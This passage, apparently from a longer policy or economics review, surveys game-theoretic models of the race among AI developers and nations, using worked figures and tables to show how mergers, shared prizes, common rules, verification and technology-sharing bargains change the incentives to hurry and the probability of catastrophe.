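With Gan's main values, *r* is 0.25% a month, *κ* is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times *B*. Three equally advanced laboratories each have a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each has an expected payoff of 2*B* if no catastrophe happens. If one laboratory takes a month longer than the others, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5%. Receiving the money a month later lowers the payoff's value by another 0.25%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

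The delay also reduces the danger from the laboratory's own research. But that research accounts for only a third of the industry's danger, so the laboratory's chance of survival improves by only a third of the reduction. Its rivals' chances improve just as much, but it ignores their benefit. The month must therefore lower the laboratory's own total hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the laboratory will accept it. (A hurdle of 8.3% means a fall of 0.083 in *H*.)

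For *n* laboratories, the same steps give a hurdle of

*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, *Π*/(*Π* + *nB*). The formula contains three motives for haste:

- *Impatience*, *r*, is the cost of receiving the payoff later.
- The *hazard externality*, (*n* − 1)*r*, arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others.
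- The *contest*, *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*, is the pull of the prize.

Laboratories keep delaying until another month would reduce the hazard too little to justify the wait. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds, so the first months of delay remove a lot of it. Each further month removes less because less hazard is left.

### From five laboratories to one

The formula and Gan's calibration give the following results:

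| Laboratories | Impatience | Externality | Contest | Hurdle | Takeoff period | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

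Gan assumes at least two laboratories, so the last row extends the formula. When *n* is 1, the externality and the contest both vanish and only *r* is left. Gan derives the same hurdle for a common rule that sets one pace for every laboratory, so the last row uses the results for three laboratories under such a rule. (The disaster probability under the rule falls to 4.1% if every laboratory also has to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety.)

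Going from five laboratories to four changes nothing, because in both cases the laboratories already use all the computing power they have not set aside for safety. Going from three to two lowers the disaster probability by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47 points. A lone laboratory would put only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, compared with 11% for each of two rivals and 50% for each of three. It still finishes eventually, because its computing power doubles every six months.

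These figures depend on illustrative inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the size of the prize. Gan then chose the value of *κ* that makes three laboratories devote half their computing power to research. The contest therefore makes up most of the hurdle largely because Gan assumed that the laboratories race this fast and set *κ* to match. The probability of disaster with three laboratories would be 49% if the contest were half as decisive and 81% if it were twice as decisive.

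The table uses Gan's main version, in which closing a laboratory does not remove its share of the danger. In the version where it does, the hurdle is similar with two laboratories (7.5%), three (8.3%) and four (8.0%). Closing one of three laboratories would hardly slow the other two, but it would remove a third of the danger at any given pace. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a disaster probability of roughly 55%, close to the 53% in the main version. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total danger rises with their number, but Gan does not prove this for other values.

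### How patient the merged project is

After a complete merger, the rate at which the project discounts future payoffs determines its safety. Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month is about 3% a year. A lone laboratory with a rate of 9% a year would finish in 55 months, with a disaster probability of 12%. At a rate of 33% a year, that probability would rise to 33%. To be as reckless as three racing laboratories, it would need a rate of about 8.3% a month, at which a payoff loses more than 60% of its value with each year of delay.

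A project may also face a deadline it did not choose. If a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, from 18 months to 30, the disaster probability falls only to 47%. A project that merged all the laboratories in one country could face such a limit if a foreign rival were a year behind.

Even a patient project has no reason to wait unless delay makes AI safer. For laboratories racing at full speed in Gan's model, an extra month of delay cuts risk by 10.8% through better safety knowledge and adds 2.6% through longer exposure to AI already in use, for a net reduction of 8.3%. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add risk, and neither racing laboratories nor a merged one would slow down.

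The model also counts danger only until the end of the takeoff period. A project that shared this belief would have a motive for haste even without rivals, because finishing sooner would end the danger sooner. For the same total danger, this motive is stronger when the dangerous period is shorter. If that danger is packed into nine months at full speed, the exposure from an extra month rises from 2.6% to 6.4%, while the benefit of extra knowledge hardly changes.

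### Removing one motive at a time

A merger can remove the contest without removing the externality, or the reverse. If three laboratories stay separate but agree to divide the prize equally, whoever finishes first, the contest disappears and the hurdle falls to 3*r*, or 0.75%. The takeoff period then lasts 55 months, and the probability of disaster is 12%.

If the laboratories still compete for the prize but each weighs the full danger from its own research, including its rivals' losses, the disaster probability is 33%. Each still loses 2.75% from a month of delay, but no longer needs a gain three times as large to justify waiting. Removing both motives lowers the probability to 6%.

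The contest's share of the danger therefore depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points between a race and a common rule, or 91%. Removing it second accounts for only 39%, and the average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. When each laboratory counts only a third of the danger from its own research, every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, weighs three times as much against that danger.

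Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology, with a disaster probability of 25% at full speed instead of 75%. The hurdle for three racing laboratories is then 1.7%, which is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the more dangerous case. Dividing the prize, which ends the contest, would lower the disaster probability from 25% to about 10%. Making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research would lower it to about 8%, and a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. Ending the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction from 25% to 3.8% if it is the first change made, 20% if it is the second, and 44% on average.

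If the technology is very dangerous, an agreement to share the prize achieves most of what a complete merger would. If it is less dangerous, the members also need to take each other's losses into account. When the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the externality would be enough to make three laboratories race at the assumed speed even without a prize.

If laboratories published all capability findings immediately, both the externality and the contest would disappear, because each laboratory's research would bring every laboratory's AI forward and add to the danger they all share. A laboratory that contributed a third of the research would cause a third of the change in both the arrival date and the danger, so it would weigh danger against delay as it would under a common rule. The hurdle would fall to *r*, as in a complete merger.

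Requiring more safety research leaves both motives in place. If three racing laboratories each had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%, about as much as if one of them disappeared. But the laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement would allow, because safer AI makes speed less risky. Gan finds a similar response when safety research itself becomes more productive: faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

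### How a merger differs from a common rule

The hurdle is the same under a common rule as for a lone laboratory, but laboratories that follow a rule remain rivals. At the pace the rule sets, another month of delay lowers a laboratory's hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% it would require if it could choose for itself. The rule therefore needs enforcement, unlike a merger under a single management.

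A common rule also leaves several dangerous AI systems in development, while a merged project may need only one. If the model fixes the danger per laboratory, a lone laboratory would finish in 55 months with a disaster probability of about 4%, while three laboratories under a common rule would take 69 months with a probability of 6%. The lone laboratory goes faster because it poses only a third of the danger, so each month of delay reduces the danger by less.

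A merger, unlike a common rule, may also pool the laboratories' computing power. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for laboratories to share computing power and data. Because this sharing would speed up progress and so increase the risk of catastrophe, the intermediary would charge a fee large enough to cover the added risk.

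In Gan's equations, by contrast, more computing power would not speed up a lone laboratory. Its pace depends on how much computing power it uses for research, and it already has far more than it wants to use. If its supply tripled, it would cut the share used for research to a third of the previous share and finish on the same date. This result relies on the simplifying assumptions that laboratories gain nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period and that safety research does not benefit from a larger total supply. If customers brought in revenue, a larger supply would let the laboratory do more research while giving up fewer of them, and it might then speed up.

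Pooling computing power is more likely to cause trouble after a partial merger that leaves many rivals. Four or five laboratories already do as much capability research as their computing power allows. If two of five merged and pooled their computing power, the new laboratory could do twice as much research as either did before, and with three rivals left, it would have reason to use at least some of the extra capacity. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that extra resources add to the danger when there are too many firms.

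### When holding back seems pointless

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down reduces the danger, because its own research adds to the danger. Slowing down looks less useful if all the danger comes from whichever developer deploys AI first and a rival is about to deploy. David Tan, a finance researcher, models this situation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Each of two players can deploy its AI now or let the other go first.

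Suppose deploying an AI lowers a player's payoff by 8, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 100. If a safe AI is worth *V* to the player who deploys it, that player's expected payoff is 0.8*V* − 20 − 8. The other player gets nothing from a safe AI but suffers equally from a disaster, so its expected payoff is −20. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy whenever *V* is above 10. The expected loss of 20 from a disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

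A player that could prevent a disaster by waiting would deploy only if *V* were above 35, because at lower values it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", where players deploy despite expecting a loss. A worse disaster widens this region. If a disaster cost each player 300, the upper limit would rise to 85 while the lower one stayed at 10.

After a complete merger, abstaining makes a difference, because nobody else will deploy if the merged project waits. The project must also count both members' losses, so it deploys only if *V* is above 60. News that a disaster would cause a loss of 300 instead of 100 would raise this threshold to 160, but it would not change what two separate rivals do. The merged project can also use the delay for safety research. In Tan's model, doubling the time spent on safety would reduce the chance of an unsafe AI from 20% to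 4%, which would lower the *V* needed to justify deployment to about 17.

Rivals could achieve the same caution by sharing the AI's value. In this example, neither would deploy at a *V* below 60 if the player that came second were guaranteed 42%. An equal split would remove any reason to deploy first.

A partial merger removes this motive only if the outsiders are far behind. Tan points out that the expected loss still cancels out with more than two players, so a single outsider ready to deploy is enough to make abstaining seem pointless. If reliable monitoring shows that no outsider could deploy for a long time, the leader can weigh the costs and benefits as if it were alone. This situation may not last, because an outsider that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe AI first.

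A partial merger could make its members more eager to be first if they trust their own safety work more than the outsider's. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for the merged project, which believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the outsider's only 75%. Letting the outsider deploy would raise the project's expected loss from 20 to 25, which lowers the value at which it deploys from 10 to 3.75. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. A merger of the most safety-conscious developers could therefore increase their haste if a rival they distrusted stayed outside.

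The argument depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waited, its rival would immediately deploy an AI just as likely to be safe as the first player's, unless the two differ in their safety work. If one player's restraint led the other to wait too, both would gain time for safety research, and the size of the disaster would matter again, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When rivals wait for one another

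Competition can also delay AI, in which case a merger may bring it forward. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms can each release an AI product now or one period later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. A firm that waits can test its product privately and learn from its rival's release, because products built on similar methods tend to share flaws. But a firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

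Suppose the whole market for a safe product is worth 1 per period and an unsafe product costs its makers a total of 1 in liability. The two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe. Tests detect 90% of unsafe products, and a firm that releases a safe product first keeps 90% of the later market. The firms' expected payoffs are then as follows:

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
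|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Firm waits | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they waited and tested, as a merged firm would. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows and as the products become more alike.

Now suppose that tests reveal nothing, the products have a 65% chance of being unsafe, and the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the later market. A merged firm would release immediately because it has a 65% chance of losing 1 and a 35% chance of earning 1 in each of the two periods, for an expected payoff of 0.05. A separate firm that released first would lose 40% of its second-period profit to its rival, which would lower its expected payoff to −0.09. The rival would learn whether the product is safe without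 risking a loss, and could expect 0.14. Neither firm wants to go first, so the product never appears unless they merge.

Choi and colleagues find that, across a wide range of values, competing firms release too early or too late to maximise their joint profit. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the market goes from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher levels of danger, the firms wait whether or not they cooperate, so a merger doesn't change the timing.

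The joint-profit benchmark differs slightly from a merger because the firms in the model coordinate when to release, but each keeps its test results to itself. A merged firm could combine the results, which would make waiting more attractive whenever the tests are informative. A merger is therefore most likely to bring release forward when a flaw shows up only in real use and the firm can withdraw the product before the harm spreads. Releasing an AI to learn about it would make no sense if a failure could be permanent.

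### What no merger counts

When developers merge, the combined project considers the losses of all its developers, but not the losses of anyone else. Gan's common rule omits the benefits to consumers and the losses of everyone else. Tan's joint threshold likewise counts a disaster twice, once for each of the two players, no matter how many other people it would harm.

This omission can make a merged project too hasty even when it has no rival and is patient. In the last example, the merged firm expects to gain 0.05 by releasing a product without useful tests. Suppose that a safe product also benefits consumers by 0.5 in each period, while an unsafe one harms other people by 1 beyond what the firm pays in liability. The release then has an expected value of −0.25 for society as a whole, including the firm. Choi and colleagues show that, when the profit from a safe product is set at 1, a lone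 firm's incentives match society's if its liability equals the total harm divided by the sum of 1 and the benefit to consumers. In this example, that liability would be 1.33 instead of 1, and the firm would no longer release the product.

None of these models includes prestige or scientific ambition. The honour of being first might work like the prize, but it could be harder to share than money, and departments within a merged project might still compete for it. A scientist who simply wants to see powerful AI exist would be more like Gan's impatient laboratory and would have the same reason to hurry after a merger as before.

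The table below lists the motives for haste that the models include. The column for a complete merger describes a case in which the members share both the gains and control, and no outside developer could finish first.

| Motive for haste | After a partial merger | After a complete merger |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for coming first | Remains towards outsiders, and is weaker in Gan's model if fewer laboratories compete | Gone |
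| Enmity | Gone between members, but may grow between them and outsiders | Gone |
| Hazard externality | Members count each other's losses but not those of outsiders | Gone between developers, but harm to everyone else remains uncounted |
| Pointless abstention | Remains if an outsider is close to deploying, and may be stronger if members distrust its safety work | Gone, because waiting now prevents deployment |
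| Impatience | Unchanged | Unchanged, and the only part of Gan's hurdle that is left |
| Value of AI itself | Unchanged | Unchanged, and may bring release forward if rivals had been waiting to learn from each other |

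## Whether rivals would join, and how outsiders respond

In the comparisons so far, the modeller decides which teams merge. Real developers would have to choose whether to join, and each would compare its prospects inside the merger with its prospects outside. Economists studying this choice in ordinary markets found that firms can lose money by merging even when the merger makes their industry as a whole more profitable.

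### The merger paradox

*Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, studies Cournot competition, in which firms sell the same product, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the firms have identical costs and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each of *n* firms earns a profit proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)².

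Suppose three firms each earn 9. If two of them merge, their joint profit falls from 18 to 16, while the outsider's profit rises from 9 to 16. The merged firm cuts its output to raise the price, and the outsider produces more to take advantage of the higher price.

Salant and colleagues show that in this market, a merger of fewer than 80% of the firms always lowers its members' combined profit, while a merger of all the firms always raises it. Any merger raises total industry profit, so when the members lose, the outsiders gain more than the members lose. Savings from closing duplicate facilities can make a losing merger profitable, but only if they exceed the loss.

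The published version, *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983), attributes these results to imposing a merger without asking whether the firms would want it. AI race models impose mergers in the same way.

A race to build AI is closer to a contest for a prize than to a market of this kind. According to *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000), merging can be profitable in a contest, depending on the number of contestants, how strongly effort determines the winner and how the merged firm competes afterwards. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Konrad, Huck and Müller) shows that whether cooperating firms withdraw some of their entries depends on the shape of the formula that turns effort into a chance of winning.

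### What a team gains by joining

Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate whether teams would want to merge, but their formulas are enough to do so. If enmity is 1 and no team knows any capabilities, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/*n*, wins with probability 1/*n* and gets nothing if it loses. Its expected payoff is therefore *μ*/*n*². In a standard lottery contest, where each contestant's chance of winning is its share of total spending, *n* equal contestants can also each expect 1/*n*² of the prize, after subtracting what they spend.

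Now suppose that *m* teams merge, keep one project and divide its payoff equally. There are *n* − *m* + 1 teams left. As long as *μ* is no higher than that number, merging pays only if

*n*² > *m*(*n* − *m* + 1)².

Two teams gain by merging if there are three in the race but lose if there are four. With five teams, at least four have to merge for the members to gain, and with ten teams, at least eight do. The condition for a race of *n* teams is the same as Salant and colleagues' condition for a market of *n* − 1 firms, so a merger needs slightly fewer members to be worthwhile in this race than in a market with the same number of firms.

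Merging firms in the market lose because outsiders take advantage of their restraint, whereas merging teams in the race lose because they give up an entry. Before two of four teams merge, they together win half of all races, with a safety level of one quarter when *μ* is 1. Afterwards, they win a third, with a safety level of one third, so their joint payoff falls from 1/8 to 1/9.

The members can avoid this loss by keeping both projects running. Suppose they choose one safety level for both projects to maximise their joint payoff. Neither project then gains by overtaking the other, so they take more precautions, but they still have two chances of winning. They can also gain by merging into one project if the prize is something they can share without dividing it. If both teams mainly want the first powerful AI to respect certain values, for example, each may get the full benefit of a joint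 success. The expected payoffs with a *μ* of 1 are as follows:

| | Before merging | One project, prize divided | Two projects, prize divided | One project, prize shared in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three merge: each member | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| Two of three merge: the outsider | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Two of four merge: each member | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
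| Two of four merge: each outsider | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.111 |

Whenever the members divide the prize, an outsider gains more than a member does. Each team would therefore prefer the others to merge without it, even when merging is better than no merger.

Keeping two projects instead of closing one makes little difference to safety in this example. With three teams at the start, the disaster probability falls from 67% to 49% if both projects continue and to 50% if one closes. With four teams, it falls from 75% to 69% if both continue and to 67% if one closes. These figures assume that the second project costs nothing to run and that the two projects' capabilities are independent.

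Merging is less attractive if each team will know its own capability when the race begins. Suppose the teams must decide whether to merge before they learn this. If two of three teams merge, keep only one project and divide the prize, each can expect 1/12, the same as without the merger, while the outsider's expected payoff doubles to 1/6.

### Holding out against a complete merger

In the base model, a complete merger produces a safe AI, so each of *n* members that divide the prize equally gets 1/*n*. This is always better for them than a race among all *n*. But if one team stays out while the rest merge, it races against a single rival and has an expected payoff of *μ*/4 (for *μ* up to 2).

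If *μ* is 1, the last team to decide gets a quarter by holding out. With three teams it would get a third by joining, so it does better to join, but with five it would get only a fifth, so it does better to hold out. A higher *μ* makes holding out more attractive because it makes the two-team race safer. If *μ* is above 4/3, even the last of three teams prefers to stay out.

The others could threaten to cancel the merger unless everyone joins, which would return a team that refused to the original race, a worse outcome for it than joining. But the threat isn't credible by itself, because at a *μ* of 1, four of five teams still gain by merging without the fifth, from 0.04 each to 0.0625. To make it credible, they would need a binding rule that cancels the merger if any team refuses, like a windfall clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs.

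Public capabilities change which mergers are worth making. In the example of A, B and C, with an enmity of one half, closing B raises A's safety level from one third to two thirds. Before any merger, the expected payoff is one third for A and one sixth each for B and C. If A and B merged and closed B's project, B's expected payoff would double to one third even if A kept the whole prize, because B also benefits when A's AI is safe. A merger between A and C would create no gain to divide, because closing C does not make A safer.

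C would gain as much as B from A and B's merger, without giving anything up. B's closure would also have to be permanent. Once A had slowed down to take two thirds of the full precautions, B could reopen its project, take slightly less than half of them and finish first. Winning would be worth nearly one half to B, compared with one third for staying closed.

### How outsiders respond to one cautious project

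A merged project's caution might lead outsiders to slow down too. Gan tests this effect by committing one of three laboratories to the very slow pace that a common rule would set. The other two reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the rule. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the common rule's gain.

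Most of this reduction comes directly from the restrained laboratory. Even if its rivals had not responded, the disaster probability would have fallen to about 61%, because the laboratory's own research accounted for a third of the danger.

The rivals respond so little because they are still racing each other. With one competitor almost out of the race, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of winning instead of one in three. By Gan's formula, this lowers their hurdle for another month of delay only from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

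The same formula shows why no laboratory would want to be the first to restrain itself. The restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Although the risk of catastrophe also falls, that laboratory's expected payoff drops by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles.

Smaller cuts do little better. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the probability of disaster falls to 68%. Under some conditions, a small cut even makes rivals speed up. When one laboratory falls slightly behind, each of the others moves closer to an even chance of winning, where a head start improves its chances most. This gives each a reason to speed up, but each also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan finds that the rivals slow down only if the prize for leadership exceeds *n*(*n* − 2) times *B*, the basic value of a surviving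 laboratory. That is 3*B* with three laboratories and 15*B* with five.

The number of outsiders should therefore matter a great deal to a cautious merged project. Suppose two of Gan's three laboratories merged and kept to the same slow pace, leaving one outsider. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that the outsider would finish in roughly 42 months, with a disaster probability of about 15%, compared with 28 months and 53% in an ordinary race between two. The outsider would have a nearly 90% chance of winning the prize and would face no other rival, so extra speed would gain it little.

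As in the base model, caution is far more effective against one rival than against two, but only if the rival believes the caution will last. The merged project would have only about a 12% chance of winning the prize, so it would be under strong pressure to speed up again.

### Mergers that stop at a border

A merger of all American companies, or all Western ones, would still leave foreign developers outside. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the research organisation RAND, model the remaining race as one between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI.

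The country that comes first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. Countries that choose the same strategy have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one quarter. The expected payoffs depend on *c* as follows:

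| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues show that it arises whenever

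(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the added risk. In this example, it is 20.

When *c* is 30, a country that expects its rival to choose the baseline does best by choosing it too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because it will suffer the added risk anyway. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the countries have to coordinate on the better one. A country will choose the baseline only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is greater than the left side of the formula divided by *c*, which here is 20/30, or two thirds.

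Verification can provide this confidence when *c* is 30. It would not help in a single round when *c* is 10, because a country would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival had not.

Verification is useful in more cases if the countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The countries can agree to stay at the baseline and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. Suppose their earnings before AGI don't depend on their strategies. A country that cheats then benefits only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the rival always responds in the next round, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI in any one round, multiplied by the gain of 20, is less than *c*. When *c* is 10, that chance must be below one half.

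Slower detection gives a cheating country more time. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round and *c* is 10, the agreement can survive at most six rounds of undetected acceleration. This calculation extends the formula of Abraham and colleagues, who assume that each country sees the other's choice after one round. In their full version, cooperation also becomes easier if careful development earns more than acceleration before AGI arrives.

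None of these games includes a merger, but a national merger could change their inputs. Pooled computing power might make acceleration more likely to succeed. If *x* fell from one quarter to one tenth, the gain from accelerating would rise from 20 to 32, and a *c* of 30 would no longer prevent a race. Safer methods could also start a race by lowering *c*. If *c* fell from 30 to 15, two countries that had been coordinating on the baseline would both accelerate, and their payoffs would fall from 60 to 45.

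A national merger could also make an agreement easier to carry out. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government can direct its companies, which is more realistic with a single national project. Sharing AGI's benefits with the country that comes second would help too. If *B* rose from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall to 10.

The main dispute about these games is how large *c* is relative to the advantage of coming first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two are connected. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would increase the risks of great power war, loss of control of the technology, and damage to liberal democracy. On this view, rational states that put survival first face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other. Abraham and colleagues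 treat *c* as independent of the prize but acknowledge that a link between them could change the countries' strategies.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less optimistic about repeated play. In Root's first game, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI. A national project that increased its lead by merging might therefore also have to consider sabotage, which the base model and Abraham and colleagues' games omit.

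### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

A leader could try to keep an outsider from racing by giving it some of the benefits of joining. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares technology and the laggard stops its own research.

In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in basic AI, each of which brings immediate benefits. Any new discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research also occasionally causes failures that harm both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to the race.

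The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only one state is experimenting and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tested.

Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. A laggard close behind may prefer to keep racing, and a leader far ahead may prefer to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this a Goldilocks effect, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, a state that researches has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses if it is one behind, and the leader refuses if the laggard is three or more behind.

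The Goldilocks effect appears when basic AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If basic AI is worth less, a large gap prevents a race because the laggard either gives up or accepts the bargain. If basic AI is worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

High stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. In the example, a state that loses the race takes a loss of 4 in every later period. If that loss falls to 1, no bargain is possible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give up its discoveries.

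A merger could therefore upset such a bargain, or make one possible, by changing the gap between the states. In this example, if the leading state merged its companies and moved from two discoveries ahead to three, it would stop sharing and the laggard would return to the race. A merger in the lagging state that cut the gap from three to two would make the bargain possible. This is an inference from the model, in which each state is a single player throughout.

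The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap would then grow until the laggard was too far behind to pose a threat, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard that expected this would return to the race before it fell that far behind. The leader would then have less reason to pay at all, so the agreement could fail from the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager find cases in which only sharing works, typically when basic discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is distant, and others in which only payments work.

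A laggard that receives a single payment in advance can take the money and continue racing unless someone enforces the contract. A court might enforce a buyout between two companies in the same country, but there may be no court that can enforce one between rival states, so sharing technology is more useful between states.

The bargain can sometimes hold without perfect monitoring. A laggard that can research in secret may still choose not to if transformative AI is probably far off or failures are very damaging. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead promise to share one piece of technology at regular intervals. This sometimes works too, but the agreement may collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to share when a transfer is due.

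Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that only stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries, including several that could have built a bomb within about a decade, objected to permanent second-class status. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them.

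The example doesn't isolate the effect of sharing technology. Security guarantees from allies also discouraged countries from building weapons. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. AI may be a harder case if basic and transformative AI rely on the same knowledge, because the leader would then be helping the laggard towards the technology the laggard had agreed not to build.

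### Paying a matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes an intermediary that pairs separate laboratories that can share complementary computing power, data or methods, and spends its fees on alignment research. Laboratories join voluntarily, so the arrangement has to benefit them.

Suppose two laboratories could gain 20 between them by sharing, but would spend 25 finding out what each has to offer, agreeing terms and checking compliance. They would not share on their own. If the intermediary does this work for a fee of 8, they keep 12. Laboratories will use the intermediary if its fee is lower than both the gain from sharing and the cost of arranging the deal themselves.

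The fee must also cover the harm from faster development. If the deal raises the chance of a disaster by four percentage points, the right fee is 8 when a disaster would cost 200 and 24 when it would cost 600. The laboratories would refuse the deal at a fee of 24. Making cooperation more valuable doesn't solve this problem, because in the proposal's formulas the fee rises in proportion to the gain. The proposal assumes that the gains far exceed any reasonable fee, but this is least likely for the most dangerous technologies. The laboratories would be right to refuse a deal that would do more harm than good, but their refusal would leave the intermediary with no money for research.

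Once two laboratories have met, they might make their next deal without paying the intermediary's fee. The intermediary can respond by excluding them from future deals. In the example, each laboratory saves 4 by avoiding the fee once but loses a net gain of 6 from every later deal. If a laboratory expects one deal per period, the threat of exclusion deters it as long as it values a payoff in the next period at more than 40% of the same payoff today. For this to work, the other laboratories must also refuse to deal with anyone the intermediary has excluded.

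The fees are meant to close Tan's "suicide region", the range of values in which developers deploy an AI despite expecting a loss. In Tan's model, this region disappears only when AI is safe enough, and how safe it must be depends on how much of the AI's value goes to the developer that comes second. In the earlier example, where the AI had a 20% chance of being unsafe, research must reduce that chance to about 2.7% if the second developer receives a fifth of the value. If the second developer receives nothing, the region remains until AI is completely safe. The fund therefore works best when the second developer also receives some of the value.

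The mechanism also requires that the research it funds improve safety without making AI much more capable, and some alignment research also advances capabilities. If too much of the money advances capabilities, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and arranging more deals doesn't help. If that share stays below a critical level, a steady flow of deals eventually closes the suicide region. But a laboratory could deploy a dangerous AI before then, and a developer that never joined would pay no fees while benefiting from any published safety research.
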